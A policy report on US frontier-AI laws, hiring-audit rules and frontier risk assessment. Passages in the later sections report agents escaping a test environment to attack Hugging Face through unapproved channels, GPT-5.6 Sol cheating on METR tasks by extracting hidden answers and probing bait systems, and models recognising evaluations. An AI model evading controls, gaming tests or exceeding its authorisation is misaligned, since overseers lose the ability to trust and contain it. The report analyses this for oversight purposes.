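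The 24-hour deadline has a similar gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the escaped model had disabled hospital equipment but no patient had yet been harmed, the loss of control would not yet be a critical safety incident on a literal reading, because it had not injured anyone. The 24-hour deadline would therefore not apply unless the model had also deceived its developer.

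The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 raised the same problem in practice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI described its agents as working around technical controls and collaborating through unapproved channels. It is debatable whether that amounts to deceiving the developer. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that SB 53 sets a high threshold for reportable incidents and that advocates of stricter regulation want to lower it. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom ordered experts on 18 September to recommend changes that would include loss-of-control incidents like this one in the definition of a reportable incident. The order suggests that the governor did not think the present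 wording clearly covers them.

A federal reporting system could eventually replace these separate deadlines. All three states' laws allow them to accept a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own, and the Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

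### Keeping a promise and reaching a standard

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to follow their own published plans, but none requires developers to meet a safety level set by the state. SB 813 and AB 1405 impose neither duty on developers.

A company whose framework sets a lax threshold can therefore comply while releasing a dangerous model, as in the earlier network-attack example. SB 53 also appears to let a company with a stricter framework relax a threshold, release the model, and publish the change with a justification up to 30 days later.

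The Illinois audit will make it harder for a developer to break a promise unnoticed. But auditors check compliance with the act and the developer's framework, and the act gives them no level of risk to measure the framework against. New York's office can demand more information, but its rulemaking power does not clearly extend to setting risk thresholds. Still, regardless of what it promises, every developer above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

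California adopted this approach after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CalMatters describes SB 53 as a compromise, and says the vetoed bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and made liability for harm clearer. Several of the largest developers strongly opposed SB 1047.

Newsom has since moved closer to the bill he rejected. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies to meet and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

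### Evidence on compliance

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, that it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce an investigation.

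If such a dispute reached court, the judge would have to interpret a text that the company itself wrote.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped before the attack. He called the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified,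 and that it would keep working with his office.

News reports describe claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, but no claim under SB 53. Those older laws may suit the case better because SB 53 contains no general duty to run tests in a secure environment, and its penalty section provides only for fines. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times as high, though the total in this case would depend on how many violations a court counts.

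As of December 2026, California is not known to have fined any developer under SB 53, and no published study appears to have measured how well companies comply with it. The statute exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders generally cannot check whether a company has filed one.

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first incident report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The states will combine and anonymize the incident data. Because so few companies are above the thresholds, the reports may have to leave out most of the detail that would show what went wrong.

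## What has been learned from rules on hiring, credit and other high-risk uses?

The state laws on frontier models are too new to show whether assessment duties change what companies do. Rules on high-risk uses of AI go back a little further, and several also require an organization to assess a system before relying on it. Colorado wrote some of the broadest of these duties but repealed them before they took effect. Federal agencies have had rules for their own AI since 2024. The best evidence comes from New York City, where researchers and state auditors have checked what happened after the city began requiring audits of hiring software in July 2023.

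### Colorado's duties and their repeal

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Developers, and the businesses that used their systems, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people who differ in traits such as race, sex or age. Reasonable care depends on what a careful business would do about risks it could foresee. The act made this standard more specific by requiring most businesses that used these systems to run a risk-management program and complete regular impact assessments, which set out a system's purpose, data and discrimination risks, and the steps taken against those risks. A business that did all this was legally presumed to have taken reasonable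 care. The attorney general could demand to see an assessment, but the business did not have to publish it.

None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis had concerns about the act from the start and called for revisions, according to the National Law Review. The start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, and the attorney general said he would not enforce the act that summer while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A federal court also blocked enforcement in April. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending suit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

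Colorado's new law applies to automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it also drops the impact assessments. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, businesses must instead give notice before using the technology, keep records for three years, explain decisions in plain language, and offer people a chance to correct their data and have a human review the outcome.

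Suppose an employer's software rejects a qualified applicant. The 2024 act would have required the employer to examine beforehand whether the software was likely to disadvantage some groups. Under the 2026 law, the applicant learns that software was involved and can correct a wrong employment date or ask a person to review the decision.

Supporters of the change objected mainly to the cost of the 2024 act. The law firm Taft, in *Colorado Act Legislation*, describes years of negotiation between groups seeking more consumer protection and those worried about the burden on companies with employees or customers in the state. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), even Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, called the earlier approach "pretty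 aggressive" and said he may have been ahead of his time. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the new law gives businesses in sectors with their own rules, including insurers, creditors and health-care providers, accommodations that the 2024 act lacked or left underdeveloped.

The argument for keeping the older duties is that discrimination by software can usually be seen only by comparing results across many people. A rejected applicant who receives a notice and a plain explanation still cannot tell whether the software rejects people over 50 twice as often as everyone else. Only the employer or the vendor has the data to find out, and the new law no longer requires them to check. Supporters of the new law can answer that ordinary discrimination law still applies, and Holland & Knight note that the new law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's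 own discriminatory use of the technology. These rules give a company some reason to check its software voluntarily, but they mostly matter after someone has sued.

Colorado's experience shows how vulnerable impact assessment duties are before they take effect. It provides little evidence of whether the assessments work, since the act never obliged anyone to complete one, and the costs were only predicted. The duties would have fallen on a great many employers, lenders and landlords, who knew they would bear the cost, while most of the people protected would never have known that an assessment had helped them. Something similar happened to New York State's rules for its own agencies. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*, legislators repeatedly enacted AI accountability requirements and then repealed them before they took effect, while they kept expanding the same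 statute's job protections for public employees, which unions could defend. The think tank opposes those job protections, but its history of the amendments doesn't depend on that view. Frontier AI laws burden far fewer companies, though those companies have much more money to spend on lobbying.

### The government's rules for its own AI

Assessment duties have lasted better inside the federal government. In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Friedler and Selbst trace the memo, through the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 on 3 April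 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo directs agencies to adopt AI faster and cut bureaucracy, but it keeps the core of the old one. It merges the earlier categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, high-impact AI.

The high-impact category covers AI used in decisions about people's rights, safety and access to services. It also covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect critical infrastructure or strategic assets, such as classified information. A system stays in the category even if a person approves the decision. The memo also lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, screening immigrants, detecting benefit fraud and hiring federal employees.

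Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment compares the expected benefit with existing processes, examines the data, and sets out possible harms and planned mitigations. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must read the reviewer's comments and sign. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, take feedback from users and the public, and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

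Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these practices. If a use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. Each waiver must be recertified annually, reported to OMB within 30 days and summarized publicly. But the officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The practices do not bind the intelligence agencies, and the memo does not cover AI in national security systems.

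It is uncertain how well agencies met the April deadline. Outside reviewers have to start with the inventories and waiver notices that agencies publish. These show which systems an agency recognized as high-impact, but not which ones it misclassified or forgot. New York's state comptroller's office raised a similar problem in a 2026 audit, which criticized New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could reflect more AI use or better reporting. News From The States reports a similar concern that, without more guidance, agencies could disagree about which systems they must list in the state's own inventory.

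### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses a covered tool must get an independent audit of it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Auditors calculate how often the tool selects people from each group, then divide each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

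In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied compliance with the law about four months after it took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found audit reports for 18 of 391 employers and notices to candidates for 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

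The study could not show whether the roughly 95 percent of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, or might not know about the law. It might have decided that its tool was not covered, still be looking for an auditor, or have completed an audit and chosen to hide it. It might have emailed its notices to candidates, which is allowed, or put the documents where the students did not find them. Some of these are violations and others are lawful, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that fail to comply.

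Much of the uncertainty comes from the city's definition of a covered tool. Software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers can properly say they are not covered if human managers play the predominant role. When the researchers asked the employers for corrections, 26 responded, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

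The sample over-represented employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices sent only after someone applied, so 5 percent is not a reliable figure for the whole city. But a larger search also found few public audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, including audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

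Published audits probably make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market failed the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have good reason to withhold an audit, because a low ratio on their website could help a rejected applicant sue. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the low share that Wright and colleagues found, because one audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent.

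Missing data makes even good results hard to trust. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 120 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If it advanced all 20 women, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. If all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the share was 28 percent. A few audits used invented applicants, in some cases with randomly generated scores. The rules also let an employer post an audit based largely or entirely on other employers' data.

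The city did little to correct any of this at first. Enforcement depended on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software screened them can't complain about it. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025 that called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said that the city's consumer and worker protection department had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. N'dure, writing on the website Employsome, cites the audit's finding that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential ones.

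The city agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting, a firm that performs these bias audits. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a bigger enforcement budget. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The early results may therefore understate what the law can do with a more active enforcer. The law may also have had some effect from the beginning, since one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York City jobs. It is unclear whether that made its hiring fairer, because nobody audits the human reviewers who replaced the software.

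### Coverage, access and consequences

An employer in New York City that decides the law does not cover it leaves no record of the decision. Wright and colleagues would instead base coverage on a tool's purpose, so that any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking is covered, however much weight the employer gives it. This would be easier to check, but it would remove an incentive to rely less on the software. OMB's approach falls between these two. A federal agency can conclude that a use on the list of those presumed high-impact is not high-impact, but an official must give the reasons in writing and the agency must publish a summary. If the city copied this, an employer that used screening software but considered itself exempt would have to say so, and inspectors would know which employers to check.

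California's thresholds for frontier developers leave less room for dispute, because a company can calculate its computing operations and revenue. The state's incident reporting is more like the city's hiring law. The reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether a silent developer had no incidents, decided that its incidents didn't count, or broke the law.

Publishing every assessment would not entirely solve this, since publication also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. Wright and colleagues suggest that a safe harbor, which gives some legal protection to those who disclose, could help. Another approach is to send full assessments to a regulator and publish less. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file their audits with the enforcing agency, which would keep them in a public repository. They found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web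 address, which erased the earlier results. A regulator with a complete file can at least see who has not submitted anything. But the comptroller's audit shows the risk of relying on the regulator alone, since a second public body had to discover how much the city had missed.

A bad result has very different consequences under these rules. A federal agency that cannot properly mitigate the risk must stop using the system. Under New York City's guidance, described in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer need not act on a poor audit, though other laws may still apply. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be illegal because of its discriminatory effect, even without intent. President Trump, however, has told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Illinois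 went further in one respect. Since January 2026, an employer there commits a civil rights violation by using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

Wright and colleagues suggest that the city set a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is "arbitrary and blunt". Employers could then no longer satisfy the law by publishing a bad result and changing nothing. A minimum would also give them more reason to choose flattering data, so the city would need better auditing than it has had so far.

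## How are the risks of a powerful model identified and measured?

Unlike an auditor of hiring software, a developer assessing catastrophic risk has no past cases to count, so it has to estimate the risk from parts it can study separately. The table shows the usual steps for assessing, for example, the risk that a model helps an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

| Step | Question | Example |
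|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Who might do what harm, and how? | An untrained person sets out to make a known virus |
| Capability needed | Where could a model make the difference? | Explaining laboratory methods and working out why an experiment failed |
| Capability test | Can the model do that? | The model answers laboratory questions that usually need an expert |
| Comparison | How much better do people do with the model than without it? | Two groups attempt the same laboratory work, one of them with the model |
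| Judgment | Does the result cross a threshold set in advance? | The company decides whether stronger safeguards are due |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, divides the same work into four functions. "Map" covers the scenario and the capability it needs, "measure" covers the test and the comparison, and "manage" covers the judgment and the organization's response. "Govern" covers who is responsible for this work and what rules they follow. NIST wrote the framework for every kind of AI, including hiring software, and left each organization to decide how much risk to accept.

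NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025) covers the most capable general-purpose models, which people could turn to harmful ends. It describes voluntary practices for developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk and manage it before release. The text is a second public draft, and NIST invited comments on it until March 2025, according to *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. These documents have some indirect legal weight because California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain their approach to incorporating national standards into their frameworks.

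### From a scenario to a capability

Developers choose tests based on how a model might cause harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two routes to severe cyber harm from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Criminals could use the model to attack well-protected systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorized. Testers study the first route by asking the model to hack something, and the second by giving it a legitimate job and watching whether it exceeds what it was authorized to do. The second route also matters during training, before the model has any customers.

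An assessor then asks what stops people from carrying out the scenario today. Making a virus takes equipment, materials and laboratory skill as well as knowledge. A model that supplies only knowledge adds little risk if people already have enough of it, however well the model does on a virology exam, but even a mediocre tutor could be dangerous if knowledge is all they lack. Exam scores can't show which case is closer to the truth, and much of the disagreement about biological risk is over that question.

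### Testing the model on its own

Many cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

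These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete them. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where every earlier model had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

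With only ten attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time by chance, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence.

The simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, they had no active defenders or security monitoring, so nobody could detect the intruder and shut it out. The result is therefore better evidence of the risk to a small company with neglected computers than to a large bank. Some skeptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, reports their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good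 argument against treating Mythos as unique, but it doesn't make either model less capable.

Another kind of test measures how long a task a model can finish alone. This is relevant to the scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve faster than people can oversee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculated the horizon from its successes and failures.

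The result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
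| Count them as failures, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures can make the model look weaker than it is, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them removes the data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust.

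METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Its own measurement contributed little to this conclusion, which relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. But the cheating itself is informative about the hacking scenario, because a model that finds a hidden answer key has shown some skill at getting around barriers and some willingness to do so without being asked.

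### Comparing people with and without the model

A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do. Testing the model alone can't show this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

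Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no instructions beyond safety training. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a type used in gene therapy. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

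The trial's main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without them (6.6 percent). With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so the result is only weak evidence that the models gave no uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

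Measures of partial progress suggest that the AI models may have helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the group with the models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with the models also succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the AI models made a person 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models may therefore have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them, but a modest benefit is most likely.

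The trial also suggests why benchmarks can mislead. Models that outscored experts on written tests often gave the novices wrong DNA sequences and materials. The researchers suggest that novices may lack the background knowledge to recognize such errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a flask.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Newer biology systems also make fewer errors in analyzing genetic sequences, one of the weaknesses that held participants back. On the other hand, the laboratory came fully equipped, which spared both groups one of the hardest parts of a real attempt. The results came out in February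 2026, six months after the last session, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the models released since, so developers have to infer those models' uplift from weaker evidence.

### Setting a threshold and judging a model against it

Developers mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, without quantifying the probability of harm. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 relates to making existing weapons, and CB-2 to making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic released the model with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to two earlier models.

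Anthropic reached this conclusion largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had judged to fall short of CB-2 a few weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Such comparisons are an efficient way to assess similar models in succession, but if Anthropic underestimated Mythos 5.1, it probably underestimated Opus 5.5 as well.

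MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, says the CB-2 question is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to replace extremely specialized expertise. It found that Anthropic's answer depended mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and judged its strategic sense, ideas and technical guidance. These exercises are closer to real use than a quiz with an answer key, but their results depend on which experts take part and how hard they test the model, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

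Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help people trying to make such a weapon. Now it must be able to stand in for scarce human experts, which is a harder test to meet. The narrower test makes sense if a shortage of leading scientists is what holds such teams back. If they lack other things too, a model could help them greatly and still fall below the threshold.

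OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document in which the company rates its models' most serious risks, has two levels. In its 2025 version, High is for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical for those that could open unprecedented new ones. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
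- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened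 a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it doesn't clearly meet the definition. The first condition requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether the attacks would also succeed against other critical systems, and it chose the more cautious answer. A company that wanted to protect a launch could have reached the opposite conclusion without misreporting any results.

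Anthropic uses a more numerical test for AI research, which is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own development. Its internal measures did not show such a doubling for Opus 5.5, and the system card says external testing was consistent with that finding. METR again did the external testing, with ten business days of access and five tasks. METR (2026) says it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold.

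### Expected harm, and how far one guess can move it

Words like "significantly" don't specify how much harm is at stake. Expected harm, the average annual loss over a very long period, is the number of attempts a year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the loss from each success.

Suppose 20 untrained people a year try to make and release a dangerous virus. Without a model, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a successful attack causes $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is 20 × 0.001 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. If a model multiplies each person's chance of success by 1.42, the central estimate from the laboratory trial, the expected loss rises by $420 million a year to $1.42 billion. The trial measured single tasks, so applying its figure to a whole attack is a large assumption. A safeguard that removed all of the added risk for $200 million a year,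 including the cost of slowing legitimate research, would be worth having.

The 1 in 1,000 is the least certain number here because there have been so few real attempts to learn from. The next table shows the results if it is ten times higher or ten times lower.

| Chance of success without the model | Expected loss without the model | Expected loss with the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
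| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $142 million | $42 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $1.42 billion | $420 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $14.2 billion | $4.2 billion |

In the first row, the safeguard costs almost five times as much as the harm it prevents, while in the last row it prevents harm worth 21 times its cost. Two people can therefore accept all the trial's findings and still disagree about whether to restrict the model. A tenfold error in the number of attempts or in the damage would have the same effect, since the calculation multiplies them all.

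Uncertainty in the trial's result also matters, but less. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, the trial's credible interval implies that the model's effect is between a reduction of $260 million a year and an increase of $1.62 billion a year. A larger trial would narrow that range but would not show how many people will try to make a virus.

This probably explains why companies prefer thresholds based on capability. They can observe whether a model builds a working attack on a browser, but they can only guess how many people would use it that way. A capability threshold still depends on such a guess, because deciding that an ability is too dangerous requires some view of who would use it and how much damage they would do. Stating these estimates as numbers at least lets other people dispute them.

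### What an assessment can miss

When an event is rare, it takes a long time to correct such estimates from experience. In the middle row of the table, the chance of ten years without a successful attack is 82 percent without the model and 75 percent with it, so ten such years would provide almost no evidence about whether the model had made attacks more likely. They would be evidence against the highest estimate, 1 in 100, because under that estimate the chance of ten years without a successful attack is only 13 percent even without the model.

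A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about being evaluated. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

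Test results can be hard to interpret, as one of OpenAI's tests of Astra shows. The company gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left other systems within reach as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may have stayed out because it keeps to its limits or because it detected the bait. OpenAI reports that Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it had not just given up. Monitoring the model in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test, could help distinguish between the two explanations.

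Developers had tested for years whether models could hack, but OpenAI devised the bait test only in response to an attack in July, when agents running a similar evaluation broke into Hugging Face from the test environment. Assessors can look only for dangers that someone has thought of, and they tend to think of new ones after an incident. This is a good reason for companies to share reports of near misses with each other. It is also a weakness of any law with a fixed list of harms, such as California's definition of catastrophic risk, unless the legislature updates the list.

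Tests also become less useful as models improve. The Decoder reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test environment, doing so well that the tests could no longer measure the full extent of their abilities. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench has the same problem. A developer can build harder tests, as OpenAI did, but each takes time and may be useful only until the next model. In the meantime, assessments rely more on expert judgment, which is harder for others to check.

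Training compute, which most frontier AI laws use to decide whom they cover, can't replace these assessments. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were versions of one model and would almost certainly fall on the same side of a 10^26 threshold, yet only the later one completed Cooling Tower. AISI concludes that its estimates can change with later iterations of a model, even without a new release. It also tracks how far a model gets through The Last Ones as it uses more tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. A tester who stops early could therefore underestimate what an attacker with a larger token budget could do with the model. Under California's rule on substantially modified models, the developer is the first to decide whether a better checkpoint needs a new transparency report.

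## What mitigation is expected, and when is it enough?

After assessing a model, a developer has to choose safeguards and decide whether they reduce the risk enough to go ahead. No state or federal law lists the safeguards a frontier model needs, so expectations come mostly from the companies' own policies. Those policies changed considerably in 2026, partly because models being tested had broken into other organizations' systems.

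### What each safeguard can stop

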